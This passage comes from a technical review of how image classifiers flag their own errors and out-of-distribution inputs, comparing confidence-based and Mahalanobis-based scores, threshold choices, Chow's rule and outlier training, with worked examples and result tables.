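The pattern also doesn't hold for all classifiers. Averly and Chao found that, among networks trained only on ImageNet photographs, those that were more accurate on renditions flagged more of them. ResNet-18 classified 33.1% of ImageNet-R correctly and accepted 84.5%, whereas an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 classified 44.0% correctly and accepted only 54.2%. The likely reason is that the stronger network is more confident on ordinary photographs, which raises the threshold, while its confidence on renditions doesn't rise as much. The number of flags depends on the gap between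 confidence on photographs and confidence on renditions, which a better classifier may narrow or widen.

### Setting the threshold on correct predictions

The conventional threshold is set to accept 95% of all ordinary photographs, including those the classifier gets wrong. The misclassified photographs tend to have low confidence, so including them lowers the threshold for every image. Averly and Chao instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified photographs. The table shows the effect on 1,000 ImageNet-R renditions with ResNet-50, calculated from their published rates. The ranges in the first row are the values consistent with those rates.

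| Score and threshold | Flagged | Errors flagged | Errors accepted | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, 95% of all photographs accepted | 284 | 233–284 | 354–405 | 0–51 |
| MSP, 95% of correct ones accepted | 471 | 420 | 218 | 51 |
| Energy, 95% of correct ones accepted | 805 | 611 | 27 | 194 |

Changing the threshold raises MSP's error recall from at most 45% to 66%, and 89% of the renditions it then flags are errors. MSP also flags more ordinary photographs, about 130 per 1,000 instead of 50, but roughly 92 of those 130 are misclassified, so most of the extra rejections do no harm. It also accepts fewer images from new classes. For pictures from SUN, a collection of scenes, the acceptance rate falls from 68.6% to 45.4%.

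Averly and Chao conclude that MSP generally performs best at telling right from wrong predictions on shifted images, but the results in the table suggest a more qualified answer. MSP makes 269 mistakes here (51 correct predictions flagged and 218 errors accepted), while energy makes 221. MSP still scores higher on F1, the measure they chose, by 69.8% to 60.4%. This is because F1 is calculated here with correct predictions as the positive class, and energy rejects more than half of them. A hospital that is especially worried about accepting errors might prefer energy at this threshold, while a photo-sorting service would not.

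F1 also complicates their other main finding, that errors on shifted images become easier to detect as the classifier becomes more robust. A rule that accepts everything has an F1 of $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, so F1 rises with accuracy even when no errors are detected. On ImageNet-R that rule would score 53.2% for ResNet-50 and 75.5% for CLIP-ResNet-50. MSP scored 69.8% and 80.3%, an improvement of about 17 points for the less robust model but only 5 for the more robust one.

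In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), Zhu, Chen and colleagues had proposed a similar rule, that a detector should reject predictions that conflict with what a person would expect. They use the human-assigned label as a stand-in for that expectation. Like Jaeger and colleagues, they object to rewarding a detector for accepting misclassified images. They set the threshold on correctly classified training images, then measure the share of test images on which the detector accepts a wrong prediction or rejects a correct one.

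Across 45 classifiers and eight test sets, no method consistently beat MSP by a significant margin. On a ResNet-50, for example, MSP had the best average when the threshold accepted 99% of the correctly classified training images. But four of the eight sets contain only new classes, so the averages depend heavily on how well a method detects new classes, as well as errors among known ones.

The choice of in-distribution images can change which detector looks better. Zhu and colleagues compared MSP with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, on four new-class sets. MSP did 27.54% worse when all validation photographs counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified ones counted. In Averly and Chao's results for the same four sets, also with a ResNet-50, the same restriction reduced MSP's disadvantage from about 28 percentage points to 9, but GradNorm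 stayed ahead. MSP gained on GradNorm in both studies, but the reversal seems less certain.

### Training a classifier to reject its errors under shift

A better threshold makes better use of an existing score, while TrustLoRA, Zhu and Zhang's method, also changes the classifier. It freezes the trained network and adds low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that adjust the network's layers. For a ResNet-18, the adapters have about 0.25 million parameters, compared with 10.9 million in the network itself.

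TrustLoRA trains one adapter to give consistent predictions for an image and two distorted copies of it, a technique called AugMix. It trains another on unrelated outlier images to spread probability evenly over the classes. It then adds the two adapters together, usually with equal weight, and uses MSP to decide what to reject. An operator can later change the weights to favour detecting one kind of failure, without retraining.

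Zhu and Zhang tested TrustLoRA on mixtures of corrupted CIFAR photographs and new-class images, with about as many misclassified corrupted images as new-class images. Their main measure was AURC, the area under the curve plotting the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted. They report it in thousandths, and lower is better. At the mildest corruption level, TrustLoRA reduced AURC from 56.04 for ordinary training to 28.68 on CIFAR-10, and from 163.66 to 129.64 on CIFAR-100. AURC fell from 188.37 to 159.67 on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes with artificial frost added.

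Those totals include new classes. For CIFAR-100, Zhu and Zhang also report how well each method handles the corrupted images on their own:

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | AURC on corrupted images | AUROC, right against wrong | AUROC, known against new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1% | 134.6 | 84.7% | 69.4% |
| AugMix adapter alone | 70.5% | 102.6 | 84.5% | 75.4% |
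| Outlier adapter alone | 64.0% | 147.1 | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| TrustLoRA | 70.3% | 107.1 | 84.0% | 83.5% |

The AugMix adapter alone has a slightly better AURC than the combination, so a team that expects corruption but no new classes has little reason to add the outlier adapter. On its own, the outlier adapter greatly improves novelty detection but leaves more errors among the accepted predictions than ordinary training does. The third column shows that none of the methods separates right from wrong predictions better than ordinary training, so the lower AURC on this dataset comes from a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-10 the separation did improve, from 88.6% to 91.4%.

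The choice of score still matters when the classifier is fixed. With the AugMix adapter, replacing MSP with energy left the predictions unchanged but raised AURC on the corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 102.6 to 124.7.

Other recent work checks the classifier's prediction against example images without changing the classifier. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) average the features of 16 training images per class to make a prototype. When CLIP predicts "seaplane", their method measures how similar the picture is to the seaplane prototype and adds that to CLIP's own confidence. The comparison uses only the predicted class, so a clear picture of a dog gets a low score if CLIP labels it a seaplane. Over 17 datasets, including ImageNet-R, Sketch, A and V2, the method improved AUROC for error detection by up to 9.14% and AURC by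 up to 51.87%. The typical gain under covariate shift may be smaller.

Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, replace the single prototype for each class with a bell-shaped distribution, which also captures how much the class's images normally vary. They report AUROC gains of 4–23% over the next best method on five ordinary datasets, with as few as ten images per class. The method depends on example images that resemble the images it will be used on. Lin and colleagues report that it still works when the two differ moderately, but photographs might be poor examples for judging sketches.

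Even with a single classifier, distance from the training set can separate errors from correct classifications much better in one dataset than in another. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a classifier that labels human subjects from measurements of their cells and rejects those whose data lie far from the training set. In a cohort measured with a different panel of markers, the threshold kept about 60% of the correctly classified subjects and 20% of the misclassified ones. In a cohort measured at a different time, it kept more than 95% of both. Accuracy was similar in the two cohorts, at 79% and 84%, so the second also contained many errors, and the threshold missed nearly all of them.

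## Distance in feature space: large deviations that leave the prediction unchanged

A feature-based detector can flag a picture for a difference that does not affect its classification, because the Mahalanobis distance depends on all the information in the features, while the network's last layer uses only some of it.

### What the last layer ignores

The last layer computes the logits $f$ from the feature vector $z$ by a linear rule:

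$$f = W^\top z + b$$

Here $W$ has one column of weights per class, and $b$ holds one constant per class. Suppose that a change in the picture, such as orange light, shifts the features by $\delta$, and that $W^\top \delta = 0$. Then

$$W^\top (z + \delta) + b = W^\top z + b$$

Every logit stays the same, and so do the predicted class, the MSP and the energy, but the Mahalanobis distance changes. If the features started at the class mean $\mu_c$, the squared distance to that mean rises from 0 to $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$. Doubling the shift quadruples the squared distance, so a large enough shift will push it above any threshold.

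A network with 512 features and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions in which the features can shift without changing the logits. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, has at least 1,048. A network with more classes than features may have no such direction, but shifts in some directions will still barely change the logits.

The same argument applies to earlier layers. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) alters a picture with heavy noise chosen so that a layer's weights cancel it. A person would dismiss the result as corrupted, but the network can't distinguish it from the original.

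An unchanged prediction can be wrong. If the network classified a dog correctly before the shift, it still does so afterwards, but a picture of a house number has no correct label when all the classes are animals, so its prediction was already wrong before the shift.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an invented classifier with only two features and two equally common classes, dogs and cats. Dog features have mean $(2, 0)$ and cat features have mean $(-2, 0)$. Within each class the features follow a Gaussian distribution, with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the dog mean is

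$$\frac{(z_1 - 2)^2}{1} + \frac{z_2^2}{0.01}$$

The class probabilities in this model are those of a softmax classifier with logits $2z_1$ and $-2z_1$, which gives

$$p(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4 z_1}}$$

The second feature no longer affects the prediction. Lee and colleagues based the Mahalanobis score on the fact that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. They reasoned that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian too.

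The detector flags any input whose squared distance to the nearer mean is above 5.99. In two dimensions, 95% of a Gaussian class lies within that distance of its own mean.

The point $(2, 1)$ has a squared distance of 100, so the detector flags it. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of about 0.9997 there, the same as at the dog mean. The point $(0, 0)$ has a squared distance of only 4 and passes, although the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 there. Every point on the line segment between the two means also passes, because its squared distance from the nearer mean is at most 4.

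The detector does little better on ordinary inputs. Of 10,000 inputs drawn from the two classes, the classifier gets about 228 wrong and the detector flags about 400, but only about 19 of the flagged inputs are misclassified. Error precision is therefore about 5% and error recall about 8%. Flagging the 400 least confident predictions instead would catch about 130 of the errors.

### Where real networks keep the two kinds of information

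In a real network, the directions of high and low variance rarely line up with single features, but the distance still splits into a sum. Let $\lambda_d$ be the variance of the training features along the $d$-th principal direction, and $l_d$ the image's displacement from the class mean along it. Then

$$(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c) = \sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Dividing by $\lambda_d$ makes small displacements count heavily wherever the training images hardly vary, as along the second axis of the example.

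Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested which feature directions a CIFAR-10 classifier needs and which the Mahalanobis detector needs. They sorted the 512 principal directions of a ResNet's features by variance and fitted simple classifiers to subsets of them. The nine directions with the most variance gave 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512. The other 503 gave 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

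Those 503 directions were enough to detect photographs of house numbers. When the distance was measured from a single overall mean, with no class information, its AUROC was 93.92% using every direction and 93.94% using only the bottom 503. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the score works mainly because of information of little use for classification. This result is good evidence for the mechanism in the two-dimensional example, although it comes from one network and one set of images very different from the training images.

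Training can also remove the information a detector needs to flag an anomaly. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers trained on a single kind of picture, such as tissue slides or satellite images. Every class shares the same general look, so representing that look doesn't help separate the classes, and training shrinks the features towards the few directions that do. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves an idealised version of this, in which the best compressed representation keeps no information about the kind of picture.

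Anomalous images had larger components outside the class directions than ordinary ones in 38 of 40 comparisons, but these components were so small that distances and logit-based scores could miss them. Even for extreme shifts, standard detectors sometimes accepted more than half of the anomalous images at the usual 95% threshold. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the network to reproduce part of the features of DINOv2, a model trained on much more varied pictures. With a ResNet-50, the share of anomalous images from other domains that the Mahalanobis distance accepted then fell by an average of 11.61 percentage points.

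So the detector can flag the dog under the street lamp only if the network's features still encode the lighting after training. An image that isn't flagged may be ordinary, or it may be unusual in a way the features no longer encode.

### New objects with familiar features

Li and colleagues gave images of dogs to a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks that was 95% accurate on its own three classes. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In the two-dimensional example, these dogs would be near $(-2, 0)$, where the distance is short and the classifier assigns a wrong label with high confidence.

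To measure how much of a detector's failure comes from such overlap, Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16) on three sets of anomalous images. These were ImageNet-OOD (new objects photographed in ImageNet's style), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each pairing of classifier and anomalous set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses labelled features to separate ImageNet images from anomalous ones.

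Real detectors don't have such labels, so the oracle's AUROC is an estimate of the best that any feature-based score could do. Its shortfall from 100% is the part of the error due to indistinguishable features. The oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

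The remaining error comes largely from directions that don't help distinguish anomalous inputs from ordinary ones but still add to the distance. The researchers found the principal directions of the ordinary and anomalous features combined, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the two vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

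Choosing the directions this way requires examples of the anomalies, and the chosen directions don't carry over to other anomalies. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse.

Earlier results also show that the useful directions in feature space depend on which datasets are compared. House numbers differed from CIFAR-10 photographs in directions of low variance. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports that CIFAR-100 differed from the similar photographs in CIFAR-10 in the 120 directions of highest variance, and that the remaining directions obscured this difference. Keeping only the high-variance directions would therefore work well for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, but would lose much of the signal that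 distinguishes house numbers.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) applies this concern to detectors that combine several scores. It fits each combination on some anomalous datasets, tests it on a held-out one, and attributes an inflated gain in earlier results to dataset identity. Error detection has a firmer basis because the last layer fixes the directions that affect the prediction, regardless of which anomalies arrive.

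### Ordinary photographs that look uncertain

Logit-based scores are unaffected by feature directions that the last layer ignores, but they can flag images that contain several known classes. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse, each of which is an ImageNet class. The classifier reasonably divides its probability among them, which lowers the top probability and makes the photograph look anomalous.

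Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the ImageNet photographs with more than one valid label. These photographs had much higher uncertainty on several logit-based scores than other ImageNet photographs from the same distribution. The scores barely separated these ambiguous photographs from the photographs of new objects in ImageNet-OOD (AUROC about 60%).

Li and colleagues count this flag as a failure, and it is one for anomaly detection, but it may be quite useful as a warning about the label. If the dataset lists only "monitor" as correct, "keyboard" counts as an error, so a probability split evenly between the two is a sensible reason to check.

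The reverse mistake, accepting anomalous images as normal, is harder to excuse. On pictures of striped textures, the logit-based scores performed about as well as guessing, because the classifier was as confident about stripes as about ordinary photographs. In a smaller test, a network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of the anomalous images at the 95% threshold, across 14 models and the three anomalous sets. These images all belong to new classes, so every one that MSP accepted was also misclassified.

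### Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM

Ren and colleagues designed the relative Mahalanobis distance to remove the directions that swamp the useful ones. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance to it:

$$\text{RMD}_k(z) = \text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

The score is the smallest $\text{RMD}_k = \text{MD}_k - \text{MD}_0$ over all classes, where $\text{MD}_k$ is the squared distance to class $k$ and $\text{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to the overall Gaussian. A deviation along a direction in which the classes don't differ adds nearly the same amount to both distances, so it almost cancels out.

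Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, keep the ignored information and add it to the logits. They find the subspace that holds most of the variation in the training features and measure the residual $r$, the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside it. They multiply its length by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that on training images it is on average as large as the top logit, and treat the result as the logit of an extra "unknown" class. The probability of that class is the anomaly score. It ranks images in the same order as

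$$\alpha \lVert r \rVert - \log \sum_i e^{f_i}$$

The second term is the energy score, so ViM is energy plus a penalty for the residual.

The two repairs give very different scores to the points in the two-dimensional example. In the table, a higher score means a more unusual input, and ViM's subspace is assumed to be the first axis.

| Point | Top-class probability | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM |
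|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$, the dog mean | 0.9997 | 0 | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| $(2, 1)$, shifted along the ignored axis | 0.9997 | 100 | −0.8 | 46.6 |
| $(0, 0)$, midway between the classes | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | −0.7 |

The relative distance gives the shifted point exactly the same score as the dog mean and ranks the coin toss as the most unusual. In this example it works as an error detector, because it depends only on the feature that determines the class. But it can no longer detect the shift, however large. ViM detects the shift easily and gives the coin toss only a slightly raised score. A team could reasonably prefer the relative distance for finding doubtful labels and ViM for finding strange pictures.

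Both repairs improved detection on real data in their original tests. The relative distance raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 74.98% to 81.08%, though plain MSP reached about 80%. The advantage disappeared when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-100. The ordinary distance then scored 94.42% and the relative one 93.09%. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the distracting features. ViM averaged 90.91% over four sets of anomalies for an ImageNet classifier, compared with 86.62% for the best earlier method.

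On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that both methods improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets, but made almost no difference or did worse for the vision transformers. Choosing directions using knowledge of the anomalies worked better than either method on every model. Li and colleagues argue that this was to be expected, because both methods use only ordinary images to learn which directions to discount.

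Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) report better results for the relative distance in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. They tested a broad range of vision models on five anomalous sets and found that it beat the ordinary distance in most settings, especially for models pre-trained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. The two studies used different models, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Janiak and colleagues also found that more accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detecting anomalies, even when accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points.

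Another repair addresses the length of the feature vector. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many networks this length varies far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. In one of them, SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors got higher anomaly scores, whether or not they were anomalous. The network classified 87.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, yet its Mahalanobis detector accepted 58.2% of the new-class images in the NINCO test set. The detector for a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy accepted only 31.3%.

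The length of a feature vector has little effect on which class is predicted. Apart from the constants in $b$, stretching the vector multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the confidence rises but the top class stays the same. Müller and Hein rescale every feature vector to length one before computing the distance. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models, and with the best model the detector accepted only 18.4% of the NINCO images.

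*MahaVar* (2026) uses the distances to the other classes. An ordinary image tends to be much closer to one class mean than to the rest, so the spread of its distances gives information that the smallest distance alone does not.

### Do these detectors answer the OOD question at all?

Li and colleagues, whose position paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, think such repairs don't address the underlying problem, which is that neither distant features nor an uncertain label shows that an image came from a different distribution. They call using classifiers trained only on known classes to detect such images fundamentally flawed, with no easy fix.

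Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. For DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points below 100%. The best practical detector scored well below the oracle.

A perfect model of the training distribution would not settle the matter either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image $x$ is anomalous depends on the ratio

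$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of ordinary images. A detector fitted only to ordinary images can estimate the bottom of this fraction, but not the top.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Ordinary values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalous values follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring each value by its distance from the ordinary mean gives an AUROC of about 85%. Scoring it by its distance from a point infinitely far to the left ranks larger values as more anomalous. This gives about 92%, even though the point is a terrible model of the ordinary data. If the anomalies had mean −2 instead, the same rule would give about 8%. The better rule depends on where the anomalies are, which nobody knows when fitting the detector.

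Li and colleagues, like Yang, Zhou and Liu, object that flagging covariate shift, here a change in appearance, works against generalisation. They add that engineers design networks to keep their predictions the same under such changes, so using those predictions to detect the changes conflicts with that design.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) measures how much detectors lose by being fitted only to ordinary data. It proves that, when the mean of Gaussian features shifts, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fitted to ordinary data depends only on the shift's Mahalanobis length, not on its direction. The detector therefore detects two shifts of equal Mahalanobis length equally well, even if one leaves every prediction unchanged and the other moves images across a class boundary.

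Balachandran then compared a reader trained on labelled examples of both groups with the best of three detectors fitted to ordinary data, using images, documents and text. The reader's advantage in AUROC was 0.1 percentage points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and mostly 2–10 points when the new class resembled the known ones. It reached 29 points in the hardest case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware. The limitation that Li and colleagues describe is therefore real, but it removes anywhere from almost none to most of the detector's practical value.

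New classes that closely resemble the training photographs are still hard to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes. It tested eight networks with 21 detectors, and every combination accepted at least 51% of these pictures at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ones. Any label the classifier gives these pictures is wrong, so each accepted picture is a missed error of the kind that anomaly detectors are most often expected to catch.

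## Networks trained to recognise outliers: why the best rules for the two tasks disagree

Engineers whose detector misses too many new objects can train the classifier to assign low confidence to outliers. This usually improves novelty detection, but it often makes the classifier's confidence a poorer guide to its errors. One reason is that the best rule for avoiding errors differs from the best rule for detecting foreign inputs, even when every relevant probability is known exactly.

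### Chow's rule and the density-ratio rule

Suppose that a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and rejecting an input costs $c$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Accepting the prediction for an input $x$ has an expected cost equal to the chance that it is wrong, $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) < 1 - c$$

This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. If rejection costs 0.2, the system should reject any prediction whose probability is below 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above that threshold doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

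For detecting foreign inputs, the costs are different. Rejecting a familiar input costs 1, accepting a foreign one costs 1, and it makes no difference what the classifier predicts. Let $\pi$ be the share of familiar inputs in the stream. At a given $x$, the expected cost of rejecting is proportional to $\pi \, p(x \mid \text{in})$ and that of accepting to $(1-\pi)\, p(x \mid \text{out})$. The system should therefore reject when

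$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} < \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If familiar and foreign inputs are equally common, the threshold is 1. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, link this rule to the Neyman–Pearson problem in classical statistics. For any fixed share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected, no other score detects more foreign inputs.

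Chow's rule does not depend on how common an input is, and the density ratio does not take its class into account. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives both as special cases of one rule that combines their criteria. The combined rule reduces to Chow's rule when there is no penalty for accepting an outlier, and to the density ratio when there is no penalty for misclassifying a known input.

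### Inputs on a line

We can reuse the invented example of dogs and cats, keeping only the first feature so that each input is a single number. The two classes are still equally common, each with variance 1, and their centres are at 2 and −2. Outliers are spread evenly from −10 to 10, so their density is 0.05 throughout that range, and they make up half the stream.

At $x = 5$, the density of known inputs is about 0.002 and the ratio is about 0.04, well below 1, so the density-ratio rule flags the input. Yet the classifier gives the class centred at 2 a probability only about two parts in a billion below 1. At $x = 0$, the density of known inputs is 0.054 and the ratio is about 1.08, so the input passes. But both classes are equally likely there, so the prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong.

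The table applies each rule to 10,000 known inputs, of which the classifier again gets about 228 wrong, and to the outliers.

| Rule | Range rejected | Known inputs rejected (of 10,000) | Errors among them (of 228) | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, $c = 0.2$ | −0.35 to 0.35 | 397 | 133 | 3.5% |
| Density ratio below 1 | below −3.66 or above 3.66 | 481 | 0 | 63% |

The density ratio rejects more known inputs than Chow's rule and catches no errors. A misclassified input would be flagged only if it lay more than five standard deviations from the centre of its own class, on the far side of the other class. Chow's rule catches 58% of the errors but accepts nearly all the outliers.

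The near-certainty at $x = 5$ depends on the assumption that labels far from the data follow the same pattern as those near it. About 96% of the inputs at that point are outliers. If they are known objects in odd conditions, and the pattern holds, almost every prediction there is right, so almost every flag is a false alarm if it is read as a warning of a wrong label. If they are new objects, about 96% of the predictions are wrong, even though the classifier reports the same probability in both cases.

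Narasimhan and colleagues attribute this failure to the classifier's probabilities, which cover only the known classes and so must sum to one even when the input probably belongs to none of them. Suppose an input has a 45% chance of being a cat, a 5% chance of being a dog and a 50% chance of being something new. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs gives "cat" 90%. It gives "cat" the same 90% when the input has a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no threshold on the top probability reproduces the optimal decision.

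The two rules agree in some places. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, give a similar example with two Gaussian classes, but the gap between their classes is sparse enough that both rules reject inputs there. The same happens in the example above if the classes are moved to −3 and 3, because the ratio at $x = 0$ then falls to about 0.09. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this agreement is why MSP, which rejects inputs in the gap, is a reasonable baseline for both tasks. The rules conflict beyond the outer edges of the classes, where MSP is high and the density ratio is low.

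### What outlier methods did to error detection

Zhu and colleagues measured how much this conflict affects real classifiers. They trained a ResNet-110, a WideResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared several OOD methods with ordinary training and MSP.

Two of the methods change the training. Outlier Exposure adds a collection of unrelated images and penalises the network for preferring any class on them. Its loss is

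$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\Vert\, p(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

where KL measures how far the network's probabilities are from an even spread, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Logit normalisation needs no outliers. It holds the length of the logit vector constant in the training loss, so the network can't reduce the loss simply by making its logits larger.

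The other methods, including ODIN, energy and ReAct, take an ordinarily trained network and change only how the system scores an image. The table gives the results for the ResNet-110, with AURC in thousandths. The "errors" columns show how well each method separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary test images. The "outliers" columns average over six sets of new-class images. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for Outlier Exposure or ReAct on these sets.

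| Method | CIFAR-10: AURC | AUROC, errors | AUROC, outliers | CIFAR-100: AURC | AUROC, errors | AUROC, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with MSP | 9.52 | 90.13% | 89.85% | 89.05 | 84.91% | 74.21% |
| Outlier Exposure | 10.10 | 90.02% | – | 103.06 | 83.81% | – |
| Logit normalisation | 12.57 | 88.82% | 94.29% | 118.00 | 79.56% | 82.50% |
| ODIN | 20.82 | 79.45% | 91.09% | 167.53 | 68.95% | 76.55% |
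| Energy | 15.13 | 84.72% | 91.15% | 128.66 | 76.80% | 76.43% |
| ReAct | 17.67 | 79.86% | – | 128.02 | 74.87% | – |

Every other method did worse than MSP at finding errors, but all those with an outlier result beat it at finding outliers. On CIFAR-10, energy gained 1.3 percentage points over MSP on outliers and lost 5.4 on errors. Logit normalisation gained 4.4 points on outliers and lost 1.3 on errors.

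Zhu and colleagues tested six OOD methods, including the maximum-logit score, on three networks and two datasets. In all 36 combinations, both AURC and error AUROC were worse than for the baseline. They saw similar harm on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50.

The size of the harm varies a lot, though. With Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, error AUROC fell by only 0.11 points for the ResNet-110 and 0.05 for the WideResNet, less than the variation between repeated training runs. But on CIFAR-100, its AURC rose clearly for all three networks. The results therefore support calling Outlier Exposure "often harmful", and support a stronger claim about the versions of ODIN and energy tested here.

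### Why correct predictions lose confidence

Zhu and colleagues found that the OOD methods left the network under-confident in its correct predictions, so the scores of correct and wrong predictions overlapped more. They argue that Outlier Exposure does this because it works much like a two-way classifier that separates known images from outliers. That task treats all known images alike, whether or not the network labels them correctly, which squeezes their confidence into a narrower range.

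The energy score, which treats lower energy as more normal, can rank a 50/50 prediction as safer than a nearly certain one. In a two-class network, logits of 10 and 0 give a nearly certain prediction and an energy of about −10.0, while logits of 10 and 10 give a 50/50 prediction and an energy of about −10.7. MSP ranks them the other way round, scoring the first at almost 100% and the second at 50%.

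Matching a network's average confidence to its accuracy can also make confidence less useful for finding errors. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%, is a popular way to improve the match. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-110, it raised AURC from 9.52 to 25.89 and cut error AUROC from 90.13% to 81.41%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information about which images are hard. If a network gave every image a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its average confidence would be correct, but the scores couldn't separate errors from correct predictions.

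Outlier Exposure may also cause more errors. In their critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with it and found that accuracy under covariate shift fell by over 10% across their datasets. They point out that the training lowers the network's confidence on a large set of inputs, some of which may be known objects that look different from the training examples. TrustLoRA's outlier adapter had a similar but milder effect. A team that uses Outlier Exposure to make a camera safer against new objects should therefore also test the camera on known objects in bad weather.

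### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy changes how the network is trained but uses no outliers. Training adjusts a network's weights to make the loss small, and many settings of the weights achieve this. A setting is a flat minimum if the loss stays small when the weights change slightly, and a sharp minimum if the loss rises quickly.

Zhu and colleagues expect correct predictions to have wider margins at a flat minimum. If a slight change to the weights can make a correct prediction wrong, the correct class was only narrowly ahead, and at a flat minimum correct predictions should survive such changes. They also expect a flat network to rely less on accidental features, such as a background shared with the wrong class, so its errors should have lower confidence. They present both ideas as conjectures and test them by experiment.

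Another reason to try it was that they had seen the ResNet-110's error AUROC fall late in ordinary training, even as its accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising. Stopping early would avoid the fall but leave a less accurate classifier.

The method combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for the worst point near the current weights $\theta$, at distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss $L$ rises fastest:

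$$\hat{\epsilon} = \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta) \rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta + \hat{\epsilon})$$

It computes the gradient at that high-loss point but applies the step, of size $\alpha$, to the original weights. Training therefore favours regions where even the worst nearby weights have a low loss. Stochastic weight averaging then averages the weights from several stages late in training, and this average tends to lie nearer the middle of a flat region. On the CIFAR datasets, averaging began at epoch 120 of 200.

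| Network and dataset | AURC, ordinary | AURC, flat minima | AUROC for errors, ordinary | AUROC for errors, flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 9.52 | 5.33 | 90.13% | 94.07% |
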